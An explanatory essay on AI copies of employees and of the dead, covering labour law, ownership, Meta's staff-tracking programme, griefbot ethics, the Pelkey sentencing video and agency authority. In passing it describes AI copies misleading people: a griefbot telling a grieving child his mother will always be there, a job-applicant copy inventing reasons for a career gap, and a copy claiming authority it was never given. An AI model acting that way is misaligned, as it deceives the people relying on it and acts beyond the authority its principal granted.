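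Within a week, Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, released a tool called anti-distillation skill. An employee gives it a document that the company has asked for, and it produces a professional-looking version without the expertise, while the employee keeps the original. China Daily tested it on advice for writing feature articles. The original advice was to open with a character doing something in a specific scene. The tool changed this to say that an opening can take different forms, depending on the effect the writer wants. Another developer's tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers decide which of their skills are hardest to replace, so that they can hand over standard procedures and keep their judgment to themselves. Both tools also affect colleagues, because new hires who read the altered documents don't learn the missing expertise either.

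### Two former employees

Caixin's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026) reported on 21 April that a gaming and media company in Shandong province had trained an AI copy of a former employee on his chat logs, documents and decision-making habits. The copy introduced itself to his colleagues as the digital avatar of a former employee and invited questions. It could answer routine questions, organise spreadsheets, prepare slides and send calendar invitations. Someone at the company said that the man had agreed to the copy, and admitted that it was not as smart as he was.

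The Shandong case became a symbol of companies exploiting former employees, although according to an anonymous source at the company, it had asked the man first. The account leaves out what he agreed to, whether the company paid him and whether he could change his mind.

Li Yao (a pseudonym), a former video editor interviewed by Luo and colleagues, apparently had no such choice. Nearly a year after she resigned, former colleagues told her that her voice was still in the company's advertisements, and she realised that the company had cloned her. She has since spent evenings scrolling through short videos to find more of the advertisements and report them to platforms. When a platform deletes one, a new version soon appears.

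### The "rights mirage"

In *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning* (2026), Yang Chen, who teaches law at City University of Hong Kong, argues that employees appear to have many legal protections against being copied but have little real control over it. He calls this a "rights mirage". His claim is more convincing for some branches of law than for others.

He argues that privacy law regulates only narrow forms of intrusive collection. That seems right in Jonas's case. A hidden camera in his office might be intrusive, but he posted his code reviews for the whole team to read.

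Chen calls data-protection law fragmented and uneven, which implies that it helps some people. In China, the law looks strong on paper. Luo and colleagues report that employers may process staff data only when managing staff requires it, as payroll does, and that lawyers disagree about whether a copy of a former employee meets this test. One Chinese lawyer told City News Service that chat records, work emails and personal work habits are all personal information, and that training an AI on them without proper consent could lead to up to seven years in prison. But the law is hard to enforce because companies seldom admit whose records they used, and employees who have left can no longer search the company's systems for evidence.

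The employer usually owns the copyright in the reviews. Even if Jonas owned it, it would do little for him, because copyright protects the wording of a text and not the method it describes. A skill file that lists his checks in new words might not infringe the copyright.

Trade-secret law lets Jonas take his general skill and experience to a competitor, but it doesn't stop his old employer from using them too. The law could even leave the company freer to copy Jonas than he is, because he would need the same code reviews to build a copy of himself for his next job, and these may contain the company's secrets.

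The right of publicity lets people control commercial use of their identity. Chen argues that it rarely covers an ordinary working identity, and Chinese law has a similar limit. A legal scholar told Luo and colleagues that an AI-generated voice, image or style of language may infringe someone's personality rights if the public would recognise the person. Hardly anyone outside the payments team would recognise Jonas from his fragments. An employee whose voice is cloned has a better case, but even Li Yao has to find the evidence herself.

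Chen argues that contract law turns unequal bargaining power into formal consent. A new hire who needs the job will probably sign whatever clause the company offers. But contracts can also protect people if someone with more bargaining power negotiates them, as the actors' union did for digital replicas.

Chen's description best fits a text-only copy of an ordinary American employee. It fits a copy of a European employee less well, because European data-protection law at least gives the employee grounds to object.

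Chen would allow copies of employees, but he proposes that employers give notice, obtain meaningful consent or bargain over the copy, accept limits on its use and pay for it, with some collective governance. For Jonas, this could mean that the company tells him before it collects his reviews, limits the copy to code review and pays him while the copy runs. Chen argues that without such rules staff will resist, share less knowledge and invest less in their own skills, which will hurt firms in ways they haven't fully considered.

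### The employers' case

Employers have good reasons to want copies. When an expert leaves, the company loses knowledge it spent years paying for, and a successor may need months to recover it. Copies have already helped Bloor Research through a phased retirement and a maternity leave. A copy can also answer questions at night or when the expert is busy.

Josh Bersin's *Arriving Now….. The Digital Twin* describes his research and advisory firm, where each of the more than 45 employees has a copy built from their emails, meetings, messages and documents. Bersin found that his customer-success team was asking his copy for advice, which saved him phone calls. Staff can also ask who last spoke to a particular client. He recommends the product and offers to demonstrate it, but gives no measurements of the time saved or of how often the copies are wrong.

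Many of these benefits don't require a copy of anyone. A good search tool could show who last spoke to a client. An engineer in Seattle told Luo and colleagues that his team had put its collective experience and security rules into skills that run the first checks on new code, without imitating any one member. A company that did the same with its reviewers' rules would keep most of Jonas's useful checks and avoid questions about using his name and manner. The case for a copy of Jonas is strongest when people need to know how he himself would weigh a difficult decision.

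### Who should own the copy

Bloor Research's *Digital twinning* describes a hypothetical sales director who trains an AI to pitch as she does. After she leaves, the copy closes deals worth millions over the next five years, and her share of the proceeds depends on who owns the copy.

| Arrangement | After she leaves | What she receives |
|---|---|---|
| The company owns the copy | The company runs it as it likes | Nothing beyond her past salary |
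| She owns it and the company rents it | She can rent it out or withdraw it | Rent for as long as the company uses it |
| The company runs it and pays royalties | The company runs it within agreed limits | A payment linked to its use |
| Staff own their work data jointly | It runs on terms that the staff negotiated together | A share set by the agreement |

Bersin favours the first arrangement. He says he is not an intellectual-property lawyer, but suggests that a company owns what its people create at work. He also sees preserving the knowledge of people who leave as a major use of copies.

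Bloor Research, which promotes digital copies of employees, takes the opposite view of its own staff's copies. Skellett, its chief analyst, told MPA that an employer only rents its employees and could rent their copies after they leave. The firm pays for results instead of time, so someone whose copy brings in business earns more. Hamilton, Bloor's research director, argues in *‘Digital Me’ is turning human capability into corporate assets* that employer ownership is "fundamentally flawed" because digitising a person's capability doesn't make it the organisation's property.

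Ownership is a practical problem for the rental model. Bloor Research promises that the person owns "the data, the model, the output", but a consultant's records are full of confidential documents that belong to clients. If he leaves, someone must remove this material from his copy, which may then be much less useful.

Kaelyn Lowmaster, a Gartner analyst, suggested to MPA that employees could receive royalties, similar to the payments American college athletes receive for their name, image and likeness. Royalties would let the company keep the copy and still pay the person. But someone would have to decide how much of a sale to credit to the copy when a product, a brand and several human colleagues also contributed.

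*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models a firm that bargains with its workers in two periods and can train an AI on records from the first. Suppose a worker produces 100 and splits the gain from her employment equally with the firm, so she earns 50. If an AI trained on her records could produce 60 without her, employing her would add only 40, and she would earn half of that, 20. If she expects this, she has a reason to withhold what she knows in the first period. The firm then loses output immediately and gets a worse AI later. Under some conditions, even the firm would be better off if it could credibly promise not to train on its workers' records.

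Some experimental evidence suggests that people do withhold information. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports on a later version of the study, with 971 participants from an online survey platform. Half watched a video explaining that records of workers' behaviour, including the participants' own survey answers, can train AI. In this group, 41% refused to share their past answers for $10, compared with 25% of those who watched a video without this information. Many participants earn extra money from surveys, so their answers are a record of their work. But refusing to sell those answers differs from withholding advice from a colleague, which has social consequences.

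Workers in the survey preferred individual ownership, which can leave them worse off than negotiating together. Suppose an AI trained on either of two engineers' records is worth 80 to a firm, and one trained on both is worth 100. If each engineer negotiates alone, her refusal would cost the firm only 20, because it would still have the other engineer's records. If she and the firm split that 20 equally, she gets 10. If the engineers negotiate together, their refusal would cost the firm the full 100, and an equal split with the firm gives them 50 in total. If the two sets of records were perfect substitutes, engineers who negotiated alone would get nothing.

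This argument depends on how easily one person's records can replace another's. Nobody else's records can produce a copy of Skellett, so a client who wants his opinion has to deal with him. Individual ownership may therefore suit him well. Jonas is in a weaker position if the company only wants strict code reviews, because another strict reviewer's records would do. Most employees are probably more like Jonas. Cullen and colleagues' model also leaves out disagreements within a union, where a star salesperson might object to sharing equally with a beginner.

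### Unions and regulators

The clearest union rules come from film and television. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA negotiated consent and pay for digital replicas, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). The 2023 agreement of the Writers Guild of America prevents studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. These unions represent people whose faces, voices and scripts are the product, so copies are easy to notice and their strikes have considerable leverage.

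Older rules may apply in other workplaces. The Canadian employment lawyer Bratt notes that a copy could count as technological change under a collective agreement, so the employer may have to notify, consult or bargain with the union. German works councils, which staff elect, have a legal say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This probably includes software that collects the traces for a copy.

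Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that the EU's rules on platform work, AI and personal data each protect workers, but that none covers every system for managing staff in conventional jobs. At the end of November, a European Commission vice-president hoped the Commission would adopt a proposed Quality Jobs Act, with a chapter on such systems, in early December. Aloisi and De Stefano want collective bargaining to cover a system's design and introduction, because staff who hear about it shortly before installation can't influence much. They cite an experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* reports that workers also have demands about copies of their managers, including a right to ask for a human instead.

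### Meta's records of staff activity

In April 2026, Meta began installing software that recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on its American employees' work computers (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI*). The company said the programme, the Model Capability Initiative, would teach AI agents to use computers, including dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. It promised not to use the data to evaluate performance, according to heise online's *After protests*.

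Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta staff could not at first opt out of having their activity recorded, and that more than 1,800 signed a petition to end the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that it would help build their replacements. Meta had cut about 8,000 jobs that year, according to TNW's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*. In June, the company let staff pause the recording for up to half an hour.

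Meta suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data. An internal notice listed 45,000 data tables, and documents described in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* mentioned private conversations and performance data. A spokesperson said Meta had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of it. By mid-September the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. The company has not explained how it used the data or said whether it trained a model on it.

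Meta's stated aim was to build a general agent that can operate a computer, so the programme is not an example of copying particular employees. But a record of everything someone types and clicks would also be useful for copying that person, and staff have to trust what the company says about how it will use the data.

### When a former engineer's copy gives bad advice

Suppose Nadia, an engineer, agrees to let her employer, a payments company, make an AI copy of her. She resigns in March, and the company keeps the copy running under her name. In September, a new hire asks it whether the software can safely resend a payment that has timed out. The copy says yes. The software then resends timed-out payments, many of which had already gone through, and 3,000 customers pay twice.

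The company has to put this right with its customers. Anjali Malik, a British employment lawyer, told MPA that employers will usually be liable for a copy's mistakes, because the law will treat the copy much like any other tool or employee. Bratt also expects employers to remain responsible for decisions in their workplaces. The company may be able to recover some of its losses from the software's vendor, depending on their contract. The company could criticise the new hire for not testing the change, but it had given him the copy to consult.

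It is hard to see why Nadia should pay, since she didn't give the advice and could neither correct the copy nor switch it off. Her consent allowed the company to build the copy, but didn't make her responsible for its answers indefinitely. She could be worse off under Bloor's model, in which she would own the copy and rent it to the company. As the supplier, she might be liable for faulty advice under the rental contract.

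Qian and Yu worry that responsibility for such systems becomes hard to assign among the person copied, the developer, the organisation and the user. In Nadia's case, it is fairly clear who should compensate the customers, but less clear who is responsible for the harm to her reputation. Qian and Yu point out that people tend to take a copy's output as the judgment of the person copied, who usually can't correct it. If the company writes "Nadia advised resending" in its incident report, her former colleagues may remember that when she applies for another job. She can reasonably ask the company to correct the report and stop using her name.

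Whether the employee can have the copy deleted depends on where she lives and how the company built it. In the European Union, if the company relies on her consent, she can withdraw it. The company must then stop using her personal data for the copy and delete whatever it has no other lawful reason to keep. It could probably keep her old code reviews, because it needs to know why the code changed. If the company relies on its legitimate interests instead, she can object, and the company would have to show compelling grounds to continue, which would be difficult for a copy that has just given dangerous advice in her name.

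A skill file is easy to delete, as is a small set of weights trained only on Nadia's records. If the company trained one model on the whole team's records, it might have to retrain the model without hers. Bloor Research says lawyers are not yet sure whether the right to deletion extends to a trained model.

In much of the United States, Nadia would depend mainly on her contract. Bratt advises that before employers introduce copies, they settle ownership, permitted use and what happens after employment ends. A fair clause could say that the company must stop using the copy on her last day unless she agrees to an extension, and that by a fixed date it must delete the skill file and any weights trained only on her. The clause should also let her see what the copy has said in her name.

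The company might offer to rename the copy "senior reviewer" instead. This would stop new hires from attributing the copy's mistakes to Nadia, but the company could go on using her judgment without paying her. The new name would also make her case harder to prove, because the copy would no longer introduce itself as her.

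## Copies of the dead

Unlike Nadia, a dead person can't ask what their copy has said or object to it. If they never agreed to a copy while alive, nobody can get their consent now, and if they did agree, they can't withdraw consent when the copy says something they would have hated. Any authority they gave others to act for them normally ended when they died.

Death also rules out the best test of a copy's accuracy, which is to ask the person new questions and compare their answers with the copy's. The builder of a griefbot can only hold back some of the person's old messages and check whether the copy predicts them. This shows little about how accurately the copy answers the questions mourners may care about most, such as what a father would have thought of a grandchild he never met.

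Corrections are also harder to judge. Live Science's *AI griefbots could change how we mourn* describes Roro, a content creator in China whose mother died of cancer after the two had a difficult relationship. Roro wrote down the main events of her mother's life for an AI platform called Xingye and kept adjusting the resulting copy, which became gentler and more attentive than her mother had been. She found the process healing. Roro chose this drift from the original, and it does no obvious harm while she remembers what she changed. But her mother can't object to the changes, and a grandchild who knows only the copy could form a false picture of her.

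### From private projects to paid services

The first griefbots were private projects. In 2016 the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda built one from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. According to Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025), the bot at first chose the most suitable sentence from his real messages, and her team later enabled it to write new ones. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2018 copy of his father answered only with quotations from his father's papers. The journalist James Vlahos made a "Dadbot" to preserve the stories of his terminally ill father, and later turned the idea into a service, HereAfter AI.

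Griefbots became widely known in 2021 through the story of Joshua Barbeau, who had used a website called Project December to chat with a simulation of his fiancée eight years after her death. According to *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025), OpenAI then cut off the site's access to its GPT-3 model, citing concerns about imitating real people without their explicit consent. Project December moved to other models and still offers to "simulate the dead" for a small fee. In China, mourners can upload a photograph and get a moving, speaking avatar for as little as 20 yuan, about $3. Elaborate video avatars can cost thousands of dollars.

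For *Synthetic afterlives*, Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025) tried four services for about two days each, using their own records to avoid upsetting anyone who was grieving. Almaya and HereAfter store recordings made by a person while alive, sort them by theme and play a suitable one when a relative asks. You, Only Virtual and Séance AI generate new replies from messages, voice recordings and a description of the person. When the researchers described the subject to You, Only Virtual as funny, kind and driven, the copy kept repeating the description.

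A playback service may choose the wrong story, but it can't invent one, so it is closer to a searchable family album than to a copy. Justin Harrison, chief executive of You, Only Virtual, argues that an imitation would not be authentic if it couldn't keep up with the times and respond to new information. Living people do change, but nobody can check whether a copy has changed as the dead person would have.

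### Three invented services

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) describes three imaginary companies and their customers to explore how griefbots could go wrong. Everything in the stories was already technically possible and legal, but they aren't evidence that such harm is common.

In the first story, Bianca misses her grandmother Laura, who died seven years ago. She uploads Laura's text and voice messages to an app called MaNana and is impressed by how well the copy reproduces Laura's accent and typing errors. She can't afford the 50-euro monthly fee, so she accepts advertising. One evening she phones the copy while cooking carbonara from Laura's recipe, and it advises her to order the dish from a delivery service instead. Bianca feels that she has disrespected Laura's memory. She can delete her account, but the app gives her no way to delete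 the copy.

The philosophers Öhman and Floridi would forbid people to make copies of relatives who had not agreed. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska consider a ban unworkable because companies would struggle to verify consent. They would instead have the app ask Bianca questions as she builds the copy, such as whether Laura ever told her how she wanted to be remembered, but a determined customer can click past them. A rule against advertising in a dead person's voice would have prevented Bianca's distress more reliably, and a regulator could enforce it without knowing what Laura wanted.

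In the second story, Anna is dying and, with her husband's agreement, trains a copy of herself on an app called Paren't for their eight-year-old son, Sam. At first it comforts him. But when Sam speaks of his mother in the past tense, the copy tells him she will always be there, and later it describes meeting him in person. Anna chose this freely, but her consent isn't enough because Sam is too young to understand what he is talking to. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would limit griefbots to adults and require warnings about the risks. They acknowledge that there is hardly any research on children, so their age limit is a precaution.

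In the third story, Henry, who is 67 and in palliative care, secretly makes a copy of himself with a service called Stay. He wants his grandchildren to know him and hopes the copy will be a meaningful farewell to his adult children, Rebecca and Simon. A few days after his funeral, both receive an email inviting them to talk to it. Simon would rather grieve in his own way and ignores the invitation, but the service sends him reminders, including emails written by the copy. Rebecca finds the copy comforting at first, but the daily conversations wear her out, and she feels guilty about stopping because she knows her father wanted them. They eventually ask the company to switch the copy off, but it refuses because Henry paid for twenty years in advance and his contract doesn't allow it.

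### Mutual consent and retirement

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend mutual consent for cases like Henry's. The person being copied should have agreed to the copy, and each person meant to talk to it should agree before the service introduces them. They also recommend keeping griefbots off social media, where relatives might come across one by accident, and blocking notifications outside the griefbot's own platform. Under these rules, Simon could have refused once and received no further messages, and Rebecca could still have accepted.

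Mutual consent would help Rebecca less. A message saying "your father made this for you" is hard to refuse a week after his funeral, however politely the company words it. Henry could have spared her that decision by asking while he was alive, when she could have told him she would prefer recordings or a letter.

An opt-out procedure lets Simon break off contact with a griefbot without affecting his sister, whereas retirement ends the copy for everyone. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would have companies respectfully retire a copy when the person who supplied the data requests it or when nobody has used it for a long time. Hollanek suggested to the University of Cambridge that this might include a digital funeral, where Bianca could say goodbye to Laura's copy. But Henry supplied his own data, so nobody living could ask for his copy to be retired. Rebecca and Simon would have to stop using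 it and wait for the company to retire it for disuse.

### Conditions for an acceptable "digital ghost"

Spitale and Germani would give that decision to Henry's heirs. It is one of several conditions that they set for an ethical "digital ghost", their term for an AI representation of a dead person:

- The person decided to have it made while alive, knowing what form it would take.
- Everyone who uses it has chosen to do so and understands what it is.
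- It draws only on material provided for this purpose, and users know what that material is.
- It makes clear, in its appearance and conversation, that it is artificial.
- It serves remembrance or support in grief, mainly in private, and not commerce, politics or legal proceedings.
- The heirs or estate can revise, pause or end it, and a company only looks after it for them.
- It has minimal power to act. It doesn't invent memories or develop beyond limits the person set.

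Two of these conditions can conflict. If Henry's heirs may revise his copy, they can make it kinder than he was or have it take their side in an old quarrel, changes he might never have allowed. The heirs may also disagree with one another. It would be safer to let any heir pause the copy but not change what it says about Henry's opinions.

Spitale and Germani also want a digital ghost to preserve what the person left rather than generate something new. Almaya and HereAfter come close to this, but most griefbots don't. Kuyda, Barbeau and Roro would all have failed the first condition, since nothing suggests that the person they missed had agreed to a copy. The conditions therefore work better as an ideal than as limits on what a grieving person may do in private. They are most useful when someone shares a copy with other people.

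### Christopher Pelkey's message to the court

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona. At the sentencing in May 2025, ten people spoke in support of Pelkey. According to NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses*, the family then played a video in which an AI likeness of Pelkey said it was a version of him "recreated through AI" and expressed forgiveness for Horcasitas.

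Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had made the video with her husband and a business partner. They didn't trust a language model to write the words, so Wales wrote what she believed her brother would have said. He was more forgiving than she was. She had asked for the maximum sentence, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The video was a recording that couldn't answer questions, so it wasn't strictly a copy of him. It still raises the central problem of griefbots, because it addressed a court in a dead man's name.

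Judge Todd Lang said he "loved that AI" and found Pelkey's forgiveness genuine. He then sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years, the maximum and more than the prosecutors had requested. Horcasitas appealed. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the State and the family replied that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from other videos that families show at sentencing. The State also argued that the message was reliable because Wales was close to her brother and the message matched something he had written, which another brother read in court.

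On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. In the opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the judges held that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between the family's belief about what Pelkey would have said and his own voice. They cited a line in which the likeness called itself a true representation of Pelkey, and wrote that "no disclaimer could cure that error". Because Horcasitas hadn't objected at the sentencing, he had to show that the error was fundamental, and the court found that it had made the procedure unfair. The court did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video.

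It is uncertain whether the video lengthened the sentence. A message of forgiveness would normally help a defendant, and the court accepted that the record didn't show exactly how the video had influenced the judge. But Lang remarked, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." Wales had written the words he was referring to, and when she spoke for herself, she had asked for the maximum sentence. Lang had apparently taken her script as evidence of her brother's wishes.

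Spitale and Germani had ruled out this use in 2025 for a different reason. They argued that dying might have changed how Pelkey saw the world, and that no record of his life could include that experience. Their reasoning would count against almost any griefbot, since all of them lack whatever the person would have learned later. The court's reason is better because it explains why Wales can still say the same things: if she reads the script herself, the judge can see whose opinion it is. She told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she is prepared to do this at the new sentencing, which had no date as of early October.

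The video met two of the conditions for a digital ghost very well: Pelkey's family controlled it, and it could not act, only recite a script. These conditions protect the dead from companies and from a model's inventions, but not from a loving relative who supplies the words. The video failed the conditions concerning Pelkey's own intent and the video's purpose. Some of its audience hadn't chosen to see it, and Wales had worried that it might upset relatives she hadn't warned. Her brother and her children loved it at once. Her mother was confused at first but now likes rewatching it.

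### Zhang Xuefeng.skill

Zhang Xuefeng was well known for advising Chinese families on university admissions. Shortly after he died, a package called "Zhang Xuefeng.skill" appeared on GitHub. Its creator claimed to have distilled Zhang's way of thinking and communicating from his books, interviews and other public material, so that an AI agent could answer questions in his voice. Qian and Yu report that people soon moved from debating whether the package was a suitable memorial to asking whether it was a new kind of appropriation.

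The package is easier to defend than a griefbot made from private messages. Zhang published his advice so that strangers would use it, and people choose to install the file, knowing from its name that it isn't Zhang. Students could always have read his books and asked themselves what he would say.

The package meets the other conditions less well. Publishing books is not the same as agreeing to be copied. The package offers the public practical advice, which goes well beyond remembrance. Heirs who wanted to withdraw it would have to find every copy users had downloaded.

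The advice is also likely to go out of date. A good choice of degree depends on current entry scores and on which graduates are finding work, and Zhang would have revised his opinions as these changed. His copy can't reliably do that, and if it recommends a degree that doesn't lead to a job, a family may blame Zhang. A search tool like the one Marchegiani proposes for patients' records would preserve most of what Zhang taught without attributing new advice to him.

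### Whether griefbots help people grieve

The theory of continuing bonds holds that mourners can recover while keeping a changed relationship with the dead. Spitale and Germani cite a finding that nearly 96% of people maintain such bonds, for example through dreams or by talking at a grave. On this view, a griefbot is another way to maintain a normal bond. But the figure measures only how common these bonds are, and talking to a griefbot differs from talking at a grave because the griefbot replies.

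Mary-Frances O'Connor, a psychologist at the University of Arizona, describes grieving as a kind of learning. According to Scientific American, she holds that the brain treats a close relationship as everlasting, and a mourner has to learn slowly that the other person is gone. In an unpublished study, she and her colleagues had widows and widowers track their daily ups and downs. At first, thinking about their spouse came with more grief than usual. After two years, most reported that such thoughts came with less grief than usual. A copy that replies at any hour might delay this change, because every reply resembles a sign that the person is still there.

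The philosopher Buben worries that some users want to replace the dead rather than remember them. The cartoonist Amy Kurzweil and the philosopher Daniel Story reply that people can respond to a griefbot as they do to a character in a novel, with real feeling but without delusion. Which description fits probably depends on how someone uses the copy. The therapist Robert Neimeyer sometimes asks patients to imagine a dead relative beside them, healed and ready to talk, and a griefbot could make one such conversation more vivid. A copy that sends a message every morning and asks the user not to leave is much more like a replacement, and companies that charge by the month have a reason to build copies of this kind.

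The most favourable evidence comes from a 2023 study by Anna Xygkou, Neimeyer and five colleagues, who interviewed ten grieving people about the chatbots they had used. Participants rated the bots above even close friends, who had seemed to want them to recover too soon. Participants also seemed more able to socialise, because they no longer worried about being a burden, though the researchers had expected them to withdraw from other people. All ten knew they were talking to a chatbot.

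Ten interviews can show how a griefbot might help people, but they can't establish how often it harms them. Even if researchers had picked ten users at random and found no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about one in four. Neimeyer estimates that 7 to 10% of bereaved people are persistently anxious about relationships, and he considers them the most at risk of addictive use. A random group of ten bereaved people would have a 35 to 48% chance of including none of them. O'Connor is more worried about people in the first shock of loss. In one study, about a third of such people felt that the dead person had contacted them.

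Individual accounts are mixed. The London journalist Lottie Hayton, who lost both parents suddenly in 2022, found AI simulations of them uncanny and distressing, and felt that they cheapened her real memories. The Scientific American writer asked a copy of his father why he had always been so selfish. It answered that he had grown up fighting for his share, and that "it's hard to unlearn things that kept you alive". This left the writer more sympathetic to his father. But the model had composed that explanation from about a dozen letters and emails and a 100-word description by the son, so it may be helpful without reflecting what his father actually thought.

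No published study appears to have followed griefbot users and similar non-users long enough to compare how they adapt. O'Connor's measure would suit such a study because it tracks whether thoughts of the dead person become easier over two years. Researchers would also need to record how often people used the copy, whether they could stop, and how they felt when a company changed it or shut it down. Until someone does this, the claims that griefbots help people heal and that they prolong grief are at most reasonable guesses.

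### Who may object in law

The law protects dead people's likenesses mainly when they have commercial value. California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025, covers digital replicas of a dead person's voice or appearance in films, other audiovisual works and sound recordings. Anyone who makes or distributes one without the rights holder's permission owes at least $10,000. The rights last 70 years after death and pass to the people the person chose or, if they chose no one, to close family. Exceptions include news, satire, scholarship and documentaries.

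The California statute applies only to people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death. A singer's daughter could use it against a studio, but Laura, an ordinary grandmother, would probably have no protection. The statute would not cover a text-only copy such as Zhang's, even if he had lived in California. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects people for at least ten years after death, whether or not they were famous. Bianca's phone calls with Laura's copy would be hard to challenge under either law because they are private.

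Chinese law gives families a broader claim. Under the Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can take action against someone who infringes the person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy. When fans made an AI avatar of the singer Qiao Renliang, his parents said it "exposed scars" and that nobody had asked them. The Code gives parents in their position grounds to sue. Zhang's close relatives could also object to the use of his name, though they would have to show the package infringed his rights. These claims belong to close relatives, so they are of little use when a relative made the copy.

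The European Union's data-protection regulation doesn't cover the dead, although member countries may add their own rules. France, for example, lets people leave instructions about how their data is handled after they die. The regulation does protect living people whose data is in a dead person's archive. Simon could object to Stay's use of his email address, and perhaps of the messages he once sent his father. He would have a legal right to make the copy stop writing to him, but not to have it switched off.

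## What a copy may decide or promise

Henry's copy could do little beyond writing to his children. A copy of a living person, connected to her mailbox and calendar, can take over much more, and she could give it increasing levels of authority. Suppose a client asks Maya's copy whether she can deliver a design by Friday.

| Power | What the copy does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Quotes Maya's message from March, which says a redesign takes her two weeks | The message is out of date |
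| Predict | Says Maya would probably find Friday too soon | Maya would have said yes |
| Advise in her name | Tells the client to launch without the new design | The client follows bad advice because it seems to come from Maya |
| Negotiate | Offers a smaller design by Friday for a lower fee | The copy concedes too much or reveals her lowest fee |
| Commit | Accepts the deadline | Maya has to work all weekend or let the client down |

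Each power depends on those below it, since a copy can't negotiate well without predicting which terms Maya would accept. Copies predict individuals only moderately well, and a wrong prediction does more harm at each higher power. The client can check the whole answer against a record only when the copy repeats something.

### Executives and managers

Allaire's copy at Circle predicts his reactions and advises staff, who then take their proposals to him. A copy of the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky gives advice in his name in about 100 conversations a day, according to The Straits Times. When the article's writer asked it about an imaginary peanut-brittle company for children, it argued that the real customers were their parents, advice that did not commit Rachitsky to anything.

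*Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (The Next Web, April 2026) described a photorealistic character that would talk to employees in the chief executive's place. Meta was training it on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and thinking about strategy. (A separate "CEO agent" finds information for Zuckerberg, which makes it an assistant.) The article, which cites the Financial Times, says the aim was to make staff feel more connected to him, and doesn't mention any power to make decisions. But if the character tells an engineer that her feature isn't worth building, she may well stop work on it, because the character looks and sounds like someone who could cancel the project.

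*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* describes six two-hour workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers discussed this kind of influence, wrote short stories about future copies of managers and acted out their reactions. They imagined copies that attended meetings, carried information between levels of the company, handled routine work and coached staff. One manager thought people would trust a leader's copy more than a human messenger, who "might distort information".

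Participants were fairly willing to let a copy approve invoices, expense claims and leave, although each approval commits the company. Some objected more to a copy attending a one-to-one meeting, even though it might not commit anyone to anything there. A junior programmer said that would be disrespectful, because she uses such meetings to show initiative. The ladder therefore measures how much harm a mistake could do, but not what people lose when their manager doesn't attend.

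One manager wanted to approve ranges of decisions in advance. Her team could then ask the copy whether she would be happy with a decision, and it would alert her when they needed her authority. She was comfortable with a copy "clarifying what's already there" but uneasy once it began "creating new responses", which is roughly the difference between repeating what she has said and predicting what she would say.

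In the workshops, a manager imagined coming back to find himself blamed for things his copy had said, and a worker expected to "take the fall" if she followed a copy's advice and it backfired. Published bands would help. A worker who followed the copy within its band would have done nothing wrong, and the manager who set the band would answer for the result. Outside the band, the worker would have to ask. Because the participants only imagined using these copies, the workshops show what people worry about but not how often it happens.

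### Job interviews

Ashutosh Garg, chief executive of the recruitment-software company Eightfold AI, recently launched TwinCafe, where job applicants build copies of themselves from a résumé, a LinkedIn profile and work samples. Stoller reports that each applicant gets a link to share, and recruiters can then question the copy about past jobs before meeting the person. Garg also expects recruiters to send their own agents to question the copies, and suggests they could interview everyone this way.

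A copy that only repeats the applicant's documents carries little risk. But Garg also wants it to "fill in the blanks", for example about a career break. If the applicant uploaded nothing about 2023, the copy must either say it doesn't know or invent a reason. "I was caring for a relative" is a plausible answer, but if it is false, the employer may later accuse her of lying on her application. Salary questions are risky even when the copy answers correctly. If a recruiter asks whether she would take $70,000 and the copy says yes, the recruiter has little reason to offer more. An applicant would be wise to limit her copy to the documents, have it refer other questions to her, and read the transcript.

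### Actual and apparent authority

In law, the person an agent acts for is the principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes agency as the capacity to create legal relations between a principal and third parties. An agent has actual authority when the principal has in fact granted that power. The authority can be express, as when a seller tells a friend to sell her piano for at least $900. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that it can also be implied, covering what the agent reasonably understands the instruction to include. The friend can presumably arrange a viewing without asking.

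Apparent authority arises when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party to believe that the agent has a power, and the third party reasonably relies on that belief. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a supplier that she is allowed to sign contracts for the bar. Her word alone shouldn't be enough, because the belief has to come from something the bar did, such as making her the manager and letting her deal with suppliers. This matters for copies because a language model can easily write that it has a power nobody gave it. If Maya's copy writes "I can agree to this for Maya", the client has weak grounds for relying on that statement, but the grounds are much stronger if Maya told her clients to settle dates with the copy.

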